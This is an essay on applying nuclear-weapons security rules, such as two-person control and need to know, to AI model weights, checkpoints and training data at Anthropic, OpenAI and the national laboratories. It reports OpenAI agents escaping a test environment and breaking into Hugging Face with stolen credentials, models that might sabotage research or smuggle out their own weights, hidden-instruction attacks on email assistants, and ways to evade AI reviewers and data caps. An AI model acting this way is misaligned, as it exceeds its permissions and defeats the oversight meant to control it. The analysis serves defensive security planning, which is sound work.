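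The task force proposes preparing the slowest parts in advance, so that a company can decide later whether to use them. This makes a late decision less damaging, but companies must still pay for buildings and special chips before they know whether they will need them. Even six months could be too long if a model's abilities improved suddenly.

Vetting is the weakness conceded most openly in these documents. A company can use only records it can lawfully obtain, which may not be enough to find an agent of a capable state. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor employees, and there is no agreed way to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard. Thiergart and colleagues say that two-person approval partly compensates for these limits and that companies may need the government's help. The working revision offers a choice between a formal government partnership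 and private vetting, and describes the partnership as stronger. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Nevo worked on both RAND reports.

Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its Red Zones. The draft raises the question of whether this certification would mean much without government accreditation. It might not, since the NSA overstated its own progress in reports after the Snowden leaks.

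None of these documents reports a trial at a working AI company. Their estimates of what would stop a spy draw on real attacks and on people who have defended against them, but their estimates of how much the rules would slow research have no comparable basis. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the standard's authors, the SL5 team is now building mock data centers in coordination with leading AI companies. These could test whether a limit on outgoing data works as designed, but measuring how much the rules slow research would require researchers to work under them.

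## What AI companies and Los Alamos do with model weights

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a form of two-person control since at least May 2025. Anyone who needs access to model weights must get a second person's approval, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Los Alamos runs a commercial AI model on a classified supercomputer, so it now has to protect a company's secrets as well as the government's.

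### Two-party approval at Anthropic

Anthropic calls its system two-party control and had discussed the idea publicly in July 2023. By May 2025 the company had automated it:

1. An employee who needs access to weights proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a justification.
3. A second party authorizes the request when the employee makes it.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

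Anthropic's system is stricter than DOE's published orders on Sigma data in two respects. It requires a reason every time, while the orders do not make the holder of a document record why a colleague needed it. It also ends access automatically, while the orders set no expiration date for an authorization.

The second party approves the access but does not have to stay and watch. An employee with permission is therefore in much the same position as someone who borrowed a classified disk from a Los Alamos library in 2008. Anthropic's description leaves out who can approve a request, whether employees can choose their own approvers, and how often approvers refuse. Much of the value of a second person depends on these details, as the earlier calculations showed.

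The control was one of more than 100 that Anthropic introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. The company had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and it said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model did not need them. AI Safety Level 3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. The standard at that level covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who are not specifically targeting Anthropic.

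Anthropic's standard excludes the insiders who would be hardest to stop. Anthropic divides risky employees into "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders by their access to the systems that process weights, not by their skill. Basic insiders have no access, while sophisticated insiders have continuing access or can request temporary access. The standard covers only basic insiders, so Anthropic does not promise to stop the people who are entitled to use the two-party system. It would not have covered Wen Ho Lee, who copied files from a system he was cleared to use.

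Two-party control still helps against other thieves. A hacker who takes over one employee's account would also have to deceive or compromise an approver, and this is the main benefit Anthropic claims. Anthropic's announcement *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists better defenses against sophisticated insiders among the company's planned improvements.

Anthropic also requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security systems. Programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and designated teams own the most important parts. To limit delays, the company uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. It believes these measures do not significantly slow its engineers, but it gives no measurements.

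An AI reviewer will not get tired or worry about offending a superior. However, an employee who wanted to hide something in a routine change could first test it on another copy of Claude and revise it until that copy no longer flagged it. Doing the same with a human colleague would arouse suspicion.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure environments where it keeps model weights, a control it considers its most unusual. As with the enclaves in the SL5 draft, the aim is to make copying a large model so slow that security staff notice the transfer and block it before it finishes.

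The table compares a hypothetical one-terabyte model (a million megabytes) with the 800 megabytes of weapon design files that Lee copied. The limits are also hypothetical, because Anthropic does not publish its own.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model | Time to copy Lee's files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | Less than 1 second |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 80 seconds |
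| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 2 hours 13 minutes |

Under the strictest of these limits, transferring the model out would take almost four months, while the weapon files would take an afternoon. A short document containing an algorithmic insight would take no noticeable time.

Even for weights, a limit on network traffic only slows copying, and the extra time is useless if nobody acts on a warning, as happened with Lee. The limit also has no effect on someone who carries a drive out of the building.

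In 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary. It expected to lower them over time until stealing weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into its systems. It also thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection, as the SL5 draft proposes for the most sensitive models. Anthropic said that setting the limits had already improved its ability to detect attacks, because staff had to work out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

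### Company policies and outside checks

Most of this evidence is Anthropic's own description of its controls. Outside auditors examined the initial design and suggested improvements that the company called important. The company also hires specialists to attempt break-ins and holds several security certifications. Its report omits the auditors' findings and the results of the attempted break-ins, so readers cannot tell how well the two-party system worked.

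Anthropic discloses some weaknesses. Its plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which means some people or systems could avoid the controls. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5% to 10% range the company had expected to need.

Weights also leave Anthropic's premises, because other firms run its models on their own computers. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access to deployed models, code review by more than one person, and protection against insiders. Each partner adds people whom Anthropic does not employ and cannot supervise directly.

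*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an outside critique, argues that the company probably falls short of the standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), even allowing for the standard's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Because the critique is not an audit, it cannot settle whether the controls work. Anthropic could answer it better by publishing its auditors' findings.

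OpenAI's recent changes concern a different kind of insider, the model itself. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, the company announced that it was tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of test environments across its research systems (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it improved its safeguards. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI added that its frontier training had no live internet access and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff.

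These measures restrict what the model itself can access, unlike need-to-know rules, which restrict people's access to it. The two overlap in practice. An AI agent that writes code for researchers needs permission to open files and run programs, and its permissions may be far broader than any one researcher's. Requiring two people to approve an employee's access to weights would achieve little if an agent could get the same access alone.

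Google and Meta let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess the risk from their internal AI agents in February and March 2026, along with agents used inside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a pilot exercise on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The exercise checked whether a model might act against its developer, so it is weak evidence about whether an employee or a foreign spy could steal the weights.

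### OpenAI's model on a classified supercomputer

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA chips designed for large scientific and AI workloads. It had been in use for less than a year on unclassified research into materials, disease and the power grid. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft would deploy the model together.

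Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced at the time that Venado would move to a classified network and that researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share it. In a second announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 28 the move was complete and Venado was running a model called o3. The planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective safeguards against biological threats. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said it was the first time OpenAI's reasoning models had been used for national security on a government computer of this kind.

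A company that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on computers that it or a partner controls, and customers send their questions there. That would not work for classified questions, so the weights had to be moved to where the classified data is kept. Neither the August announcement nor NNSA's (2025) version of it explains how the weights reached Venado, who at the laboratories can open the files, or whether OpenAI's staff still have any role in running the model.

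Because of how such systems work, a physicist can put questions to o3 without being able to copy its weights, just as a member of the public can. Only the people who install the model and administer the machine need access to the weight files. If Los Alamos limits access to these people, far fewer people could steal the weights than use the model.

This still leaves the system administrators, for whom the three laboratories have published no two-person rule. DOE's two-person rule for moving files off classified computers, which dates from the Lee case, might help. If it is still in force at Los Alamos, nobody would be allowed to take o3's weights off Venado without a second person, although DOE adopted the rule to protect weapon data, not commercial software.

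The installation also raises a need-to-know problem for weapon data. If researchers give the model such data, DOE's network rule applies, which requires a need to know for the specific information. A shared model can meet this requirement if the system keeps each user's documents and conversations separate. Meeting it is harder if the model can search a common library for all users, because the software must then check each user's permissions before retrieving anything. A model trained on weapon data would raise a further problem, which the next section discusses.

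OpenAI also accepted a risk when it gave a copy of o3, then one of its most advanced models, to Los Alamos, which had a long record of losing track of disks. But the laboratory had guards, cleared staff and a classified network, which few of OpenAI's ordinary partners could match. Weights may well be safer at a weapons laboratory than in the commercial data centers where o3 was already running.

As of August 2025, Los Alamos also planned to install another AI supercomputer in 2026, this time for basic scientific research. If the laboratory puts commercial weights on that machine, it will have to decide whether to protect them as closely as those on Venado.

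### What NSPM-11 requires

The government now wants more installations of this kind. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It replaced an earlier memorandum on the same subject and set a series of deadlines.

| Task | Deadline |
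|---|---|
| Plan for computing power, including high-security AI facilities | 90 days (early September 2026) |
| Classified annex on sensitive issues | 90 days |
| Faster purchasing of advanced models from several companies | 120 days (early October 2026) |
| Partnerships to help willing companies protect their technology | 120 days |
| Shared exchanges of data and models for national security agencies | 120 days |
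| Strategy with baseline security practices for AI | 120 days |

Several of these tasks would increase the number of copies of model weights. Under the exchanges, agencies would share models across "multiple enclaves", or separately protected networks. Each network holding the weights needs its own administrators, and each administrator is another person who might be able to copy the weights. The memorandum contains no two-person rule for weights and no need-to-know test for access to models. The baseline practices or the classified annex could add either.

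The memorandum also forbids arrangements that let a company disable an AI system the armed forces or intelligence agencies depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The government can enforce this most easily when it holds the weights itself, as at Los Alamos. A developer that delivers weights on these terms can no longer switch off a stolen or misused copy, at least on the government's side, and has to rely on the agency's security.

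The partnerships could, however, help companies vet their employees, which the SL5 draft treats as a weak point of private security. NSPM-11 lists vetting among the services agencies may offer, along with threat intelligence, joint exercises, research, and better protection for data centers. Companies can decline any of these services, and the memorandum does not require agencies to offer all of them.

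The memorandum also directs the secretary of energy to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that applies AI to science, including in partnership with companies. The three weapons laboratories belong to that department, so more commercial models may reach their classified networks. Here, as in most of the memorandum, the president asks for wider use of AI and leaves the access rules to the agencies.

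### Evidence that METR could not publish

Rules that keep secrets from competitors can also keep them from people who check whether a company is safe. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR's staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

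METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the increase, perhaps 80%, to AI. One important source was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into a single score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

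METR and Anthropic had agreed that Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from METR's published assessment, and that METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

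Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because an outline of how a company doubled its pace of improvement might contain algorithmic insights that a rival or a foreign government could use, and it could not be recalled once published. Anthropic let qualified outsiders see the evidence and broadly agrees with their conclusions, so it does not appear to have used the redactions to suppress an unwelcome finding.

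Readers, however, have to trust METR's judgment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on December 4. White acknowledged that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

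Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the request to a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but argued that this was no reason to keep them from a parliamentary committee. Requests from members of the US Congress for classified nuclear information are subject to a need-to-know rule. Anthropic's secrets are not classified, so that rule does not apply, and the company is largely deciding for itself who needs to know.

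Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models raises a harder question about what the company was protecting. METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

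The difference matters because Anthropic uses a threshold for accelerated research as an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could probably have told the public it was unsure without explaining how it had accelerated its research. Outside access worked as a correction here because METR could compare the public claim with the private one and report the discrepancy.

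The redactions also seem to depend on the subject. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that a model might sabotage its work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed both the company's argument and its redactions for the public version. In the exercise with four companies that spring, METR found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Those assessments were about how models might misbehave, whereas the November assessment covered how Anthropic improves them, which is much closer to the knowledge its competitors want.

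### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought METR in for another investigation in the summer of 2026, after a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment in July and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its findings in late August. On October 1 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

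ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

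OpenAI disputes this. On October 9 it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not identify the information or the policies.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have a legitimate reason to talk to an outside investigator and still share more than the company allowed, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against employees who have criticized it. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule without knowing what they shared. If the details are sensitive, OpenAI has good reason not to publish them.

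An AI company might partly solve the problem in Balesni's case by labeling redacted documents and recording changes to them, as DOE does with Sigma documents, and by using trained reviewers like those at Los Alamos. If a reviewer has approved the version that goes to an outsider, the parties to a later dispute can check a record instead of relying on two people's memories. The review would delay each exchange. It would also give the company another chance to withhold something embarrassing, unless the reviewer were independent of the managers whose work was under investigation.

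The three researchers feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work there. Los Alamos employees had described a similar effect to Baker and Hamilton in 2000. To find its own mistakes, a laboratory needs employees who will report them, and employees are less likely to do so if they cannot tell in advance which conversations might get them fired.

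## Applying the nuclear rules to weights, checkpoints and training data

Whether a nuclear control suits an AI company depends mostly on how people use the asset it protects. A warhead can stay behind two locks for months, but researchers may start the same model thousands of times a day, and training software writes new checkpoints through the night.

| Asset | Who needs it | How often | Closest nuclear control |
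|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Many people run the model, but few need the file | Constantly | Two people to move a file off a classified computer |
| Checkpoints | Training engineers and some researchers | The newest after a failure, older ones occasionally | Accountable matter, with prompt destruction |
| Training data | Data teams and training software | In every training run | Need to know and compartments |
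| Algorithmic insights | Researchers who build on them | Daily, often in conversation | Access lists, or open discussion within a vetted group |

### Weights

Most researchers need a model's answers, which they can get without access to the weight file. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that other software reach a model only through a narrow interface. Someone who asks enough questions through that interface may still be able to work out part of the weights or train an imitation on the answers, so the company also has to watch for unusual patterns of use.

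Some work does need the weights directly. Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), running the model, and interpretability research. But even then, software usually opens the file. An engineer who starts a training run has a program load the weights onto the chips and doesn't need a copy.

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, fills a 2-terabyte file if each parameter takes up two bytes. Sending that file out would take 185 days at 1 megabit per second, or 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Compressing it would shorten these times, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns.

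*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that a strict cap on outgoing data can also delay legitimate answers. This is a small problem for text, because a cap of one megabit per second allows about 20,000 English words a second, or 100 for each of 200 researchers, which is faster than anyone reads.

The cap restricts interpretability research much more. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, or fragment of text, recording all of them takes 2 megabytes per token. Exporting the record for a single page of 500 tokens would take more than two hours at 1 megabit per second, so researchers would have to analyze it where the weights are.

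A company could also set different caps for different models. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests limiting the strongest models to very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes requiring every message that leaves the server to match an incoming request, so that someone inside could not start a transfer without outside help.

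Caps on outbound data work only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. A specialized model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, and someone could copy it out in less than two days at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that such cases need other controls.

### The cost of approvals

A company copying the strictest nuclear practice might require a second person every time someone loaded the weights. The table shows estimates of the time approvers would spend under this rule and two narrower ones. Every input is an assumption: 200 researchers, ten loads each per day, a five-day week, and the number and length of approvals shown.

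| What needs approval | Requests per day | Minutes each | Approvers' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every load | 2,000 | 2 | 67 hours |
| Each researcher's access, renewed weekly | 40 | 2 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Exports of weights and changes to the access system | 10 | 15 | 2 hours 30 minutes |

Approving all 2,000 loads a day would occupy more than eight people full time. If researchers waited five minutes for each answer, they would lose another 167 hours a day in total. Approvers handling that many requests would probably start saying yes out of habit.

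The rule would also apply to the wrong act, since a thief gets a copy of a model by exporting the file, not by loading it onto the company's own chips. Changes to the access system need the same protection as exports, because anyone who can alter permissions, raise the cap on outgoing data or switch off the logs can arrange an export later. Requests for either should be few enough that an approver can spend 15 minutes on each and call the person who made it.

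Weekly renewal is a reasonable addition. Like the expiring permissions at Anthropic, it would prevent access from outlasting a project.

Some acts should not require two people. In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring a second approval when safety depends on an immediate response. By the same reasoning, one person should be able to revoke an account or stop a suspicious transfer alone, at any hour. Restoring access can wait for a second person, as it should have when the Los Alamos help desk reactivated Wen Ho Lee's account.

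### Checkpoints

A checkpoint can be several times as large as the model because common training methods keep extra numbers for each parameter, such as a running average of its recent adjustments. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), these numbers take up most of the checkpoint, and engineers can't successfully restart training without them.

*BitSnap* (2025) gives a size of 2.3 terabytes for a checkpoint of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, or about 13 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take up 13 terabytes, and 100 of them 1,300 terabytes. Storing the numbers in a more compact format would take less space.

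A thief needs only the 2 terabytes of weights in one late checkpoint to get a working model. The large total size therefore gives little protection, and each additional copy is another file whose permissions someone could set wrongly.

Few people need most of these copies. Engineers who run the training need the newest checkpoints in full so they can restart from one if a machine fails or the training goes wrong. Researchers who study how a model acquires an ability need the weights from several stages but rarely the training state. Safety staff may need an early version to find out when a bad behavior first appeared.

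A company could keep the three newest checkpoints in full and only the weights from ten earlier stages. In the example, this would cut the total by about 95%, from 1,300 terabytes to 59. Engineers could delete an older checkpoint's training state once they had confirmed that a newer one loaded correctly. They could delete the earlier weights when the studies that used them ended, unless an investigation or a legal duty required keeping them.

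The nuclear rule on extra copies fits weights, checkpoints and training data well. The Department of Energy's current order on weapon data requires sites to keep "multiple copies, obsolete matter, and classified waste" to a minimum. Los Alamos followed the same principle when it destroyed unneeded disks during its 2004 shutdown.

Checkpoints are also easier to account for than disks were. Training software can number each checkpoint as it writes the file, which avoids entries for items that never existed, like the two Los Alamos disks, and deletion software can close the record when it removes the file. Because an inventory can't reveal unauthorized copies, the company would also need a log of every person and program that read the file.

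Permanently deleting a model's last full checkpoint should require two people. Such deletions are rare, and a saboteur or a mistyped command could otherwise destroy months of work.

### Training data

Training data need protection from tampering as well as theft. Someone who slips in false or malicious examples may be able to change how the finished model behaves. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it, with people reviewing what the software flags. They concede that no available method reliably detects tampering by a sophisticated attacker.

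DOE's two-person rule for opening weapon testers guards against similar sabotage. A data team could likewise require a second person to approve changes to a finished dataset but let its members read and sample the data alone.

Reading is harder to control once a model has learned from the data. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on reports from two compartments, A and B. Training on both adjusts the same weights, and nothing in the finished file shows which report influenced which weight. A user cleared only for A can then ask a question and get an answer based on B. The model may repeat a sentence from a report, or it may paraphrase the secret so that a search for the original wording would miss it.

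Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose that a person may use a model fine-tuned on sensitive documents only if that person is allowed to read every one of them. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a product based on the idea, so they had an interest in the conclusion. But the rule follows from need to know, assuming that a model might reveal anything it has learned.

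Under this rule, a model trained on Sigma 14, 15 and 20 data could serve only the very few people who have all three authorizations and a reason to see every report used in the training.

There are three main ways to let more people use AI with restricted data.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Each model learns only from documents that all its users may read | The number of models grows quickly |
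| Retrieval for each user | The model learns no secrets, and software gives it documents the user may read | The model has less specialized knowledge, and the permissions must be right |
| Filtering | One model learns everything, and software blocks forbidden answers | A filter can't reliably recognize a secret |

**Separate models** follow the compartments most closely. Three compartments allow eight combinations of access, including no access, but ten allow 1,024. *SecureLLM* (2024) avoids building a model for each combination. It stores what a model learns from each compartment in a small add-on and connects only the add-ons a user may have, so ten compartments need ten add-ons. However, models do poorly on questions that require several add-ons at once, so Szilard's complaint about compartments applies here too. According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission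 Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), upkeep also becomes burdensome as the number of roles grows.

As a compromise, *DOMBA* (2024) describes training two models on different restricted data and combining their predictions, so that a secret in only one dataset is unlikely to appear in the answer. This works only if the two datasets share no secrets, and making disclosure unlikely is a weaker standard than DOE's.

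**Retrieval** keeps secrets out of the weights. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who works on Iraq. When she asks a question, software searches a library of documents she is cleared to read and passes the relevant ones to the model. If she asks about secret agents in China, her library contains no reports on them, and the model has never been given those reports.

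Relying on retrieval alone loses some ability, because fine-tuning teaches a model a specialized subject better, according to Bhatt and colleagues. They recommend using the two together. They also describe a risk when an answer goes to several people. Suppose Alice uses an assistant to reply to an email from Bob. Bob can hide instructions in his message that make the assistant look up Alice's files and conceal their contents in the reply, and this can work even if a person reviews the reply. The software must therefore check that everyone who will receive the answer is allowed to see the documents used to produce it.

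**Filtering** is the easiest method to add and the weakest. A filter can recognize a bank account number by its format, but can't detect whether a paragraph of advice came from a report the user was not allowed to read. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes add-ons that reveal, mask or blur private details according to the user's permissions. These add-ons suit names and addresses better than weapon design ideas, which have no standard format.

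*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested whether models could keep a secret by themselves. The researchers gave a model a secret word, told it not to reveal the word, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but it influenced what the models wrote. A secret about money, for example, might lead a model to write of "running out of money" in a report on something else. In a test with two possible answers, the leakage was 83% to 84% for models with at least 12 billion parameters from two families, while models with 3 and 8 billion showed none. The secrets were in the instructions and not the training data, so the experiment does not measure leakage from trained weights, but it does show that a filter looking for forbidden words can pass a text that gives the secret away.

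### What the weapons laboratories have published

The weapons laboratories have mostly described retrieval systems. Bartman (2026), in *Fetching for knowledge*, an article from Los Alamos, describes Terrier, a chatbot on the laboratory's classified network that searches more than two million documents. It returns results from the documents instead of a general answer. Bartman reports that the team overcame several obstacles, including making sure users had the right clearance and need to know, but does not explain how they solved that one.

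Terrier may also raise a compilation problem. It joins collections that used to be separate, and language models extract keywords from the documents to build a map of weapons concepts and the links between them. The map could reveal a connection that no single document does. Los Alamos would have to classify the map by what it shows as a whole, and check that search results do not reveal the titles or subjects of documents the user is not allowed to open.

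*Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) describes a similar service at Livermore that lets a project upload its own documents. The system verifies each user's identity before searching those documents. This works as a compartment if everyone on the project needs every document, but a large project would need finer permissions. Slides from Sandia describe ATLAS, a self-contained retrieval tool built by a laboratory with limited ability to share data "amongst systems and people."

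The three laboratories have also trained a model together. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes a prototype called Chandler. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data, which never left the laboratory, then sent the updated weights to the others. Software averaged the three sets of weights, and the process began again.

This method, called federated learning, avoids moving the data but doesn't settle who may use the resulting model. The averaged weights contain what the model learned at all three laboratories, so if it memorized a Sandia report, a Livermore user might be able to extract it. The researchers are still working on ways to keep the model from memorizing or reproducing the data. Under the rule Bhatt and colleagues propose, each user would need permission to see all three datasets.

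More training on secret data is likely. Si Hammond, an NNSA program director, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified datasets. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services, that will host its first work for the Genesis Mission. The agency said the system would maintain boundaries between users but gave no details. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon also wants companies to train models on military secrets in approved data centers. Company staff would need clearances for access. These controls would protect the data during training, but the Pentagon would still have to decide who could use each finished model.

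### Complete designs and divided models

DOE's former Sigma 18 rule applied a label to a set of drawings even though no single drawing needed that label. A model's weights also come in parts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes how software divides a large model among chips during training. Different groups of chips hold different layers, and within a layer, different chips hold different "experts," which are sections of the model that process only some of the text. Other chips hold duplicates of these parts.

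Engineers divide a model among machines because a single chip is too small to hold it, not to keep secrets. The division offers some protection, since a thief who broke into one machine would get only part of the model, and a few layers are probably less useful alone than a drawing of a weapon component, which can teach an engineer something by itself. But the same administrators usually control all the machines, duplicates give a thief more than one place to find each part, and a checkpoint brings the parts together in one storage system.

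Unlike a share of a divided key, each part of a model gives whoever holds it some of the exact weights. To make splitting a model a real two-person control, a company would have to encrypt the parts with different keys, give the keys to different people, and prevent any one administrator from reading the chips' memory while the model runs.

A company can still close the gap in Sigma 18 that let someone assemble a complete design one drawing at a time. Software could track how much of a model each account had read over several months and require a second approval before the total passed, say, 10%. The same method would work for a collection of training data or the documents about one algorithmic insight.

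### Where the comparison fails

Locks and divided codes suit nuclear weapons because the weapons are almost never used and can stay locked for years. A company can't keep a model locked while customers and researchers are using it, so the controls have to cover the machines that use the weights and the people who administer those machines.

The nuclear rules fit insights less well, because a person can pass on an insight in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so protecting the weights also partly protects the insights. To protect insights further, a company has to choose between dividing its researchers into compartments and trusting a vetted group to talk freely, as Oppenheimer did.

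The law also protects nuclear secrets more strongly than it protects an AI company's. The Department of Energy reminded contractors in a 2011 order that violating the rules for Restricted Data could lead to civil penalties under the Atomic Energy Act, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The Act's penalties do not apply to an AI company's secrets, though the company can dismiss an employee or sue, and prosecutors can charge someone with stealing trade secrets. A company's discovery is also not secret by law from the moment it is made, and a competitor that finds the same technique independently can use or publish it.

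This weakens deterrence, especially against someone who plans to leave the country. It also makes records more important, because a company claiming a trade secret in court generally has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect it.

### AI agents that hold access

DOE's order on weapon data is written for people with clearances. AI agents have neither a clearance nor a need to know of their own, so they act with permissions that people give them. According to Westlund's slides, Livermore users can create digital tokens that let programs connect to the laboratory's systems automatically, and one planned use of its catalog is for agents to find approved datasets and models.

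Permissions that are slightly too broad for a person can be far too broad for an agent working for her, because the agent can read much faster. A physicist with overly broad permissions could misuse only the files she had time to open, a limit the nuclear rules never had to state. An agent that opened one document per second could get through two million, the size of Terrier's collection, in 23 days.

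In other ways, need to know is easier to apply to agents. A person's duties are broad and change from week to week, whereas an agent often begins with a written task. Software can give it only the files the task requires, limit how many it opens, and revoke its access when the task ends. The company can also delete an agent's working memory, which it can't do with an employee's. Each agent should have its own name in the logs, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the physicist or her agent opened a file.

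None of this protects against a model that tries to get around its limits. Thiergart and colleagues call AI that might sabotage research or smuggle out its own weights a distinct form of insider threat. Many of their defenses against foreign states would also help against this threat, but the first draft of their standard has no measures specifically for it.

### Can an agent be the second person?

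As the rules are written, it can't. NIST's text on dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, requires the approval of "two authorized individuals."

The person making a request could also get past the agent and, in effect, act alone. They write the justification, and could phrase it to mislead the agent or hide instructions in it. They could also rehearse the request on another copy of the model, a weakness that Anthropic's AI code reviews share.

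Two agents are no better, especially if they run on the same model. A request that deceives one will probably deceive the other, which is the kind of common-mode error that Sagan described. If a model tried to copy its own weights, a second instance of it could not be relied on to stop it. A model from another company would share fewer of the same weaknesses, but the laboratory would then rely partly on that company's software to protect its weights.

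Two people should have to approve an AI agent's request to export weights, and one of them should have no part in the agent's task. If the employee who assigned the task could approve the request alone, that employee could use the agent to get around the two-person rule.

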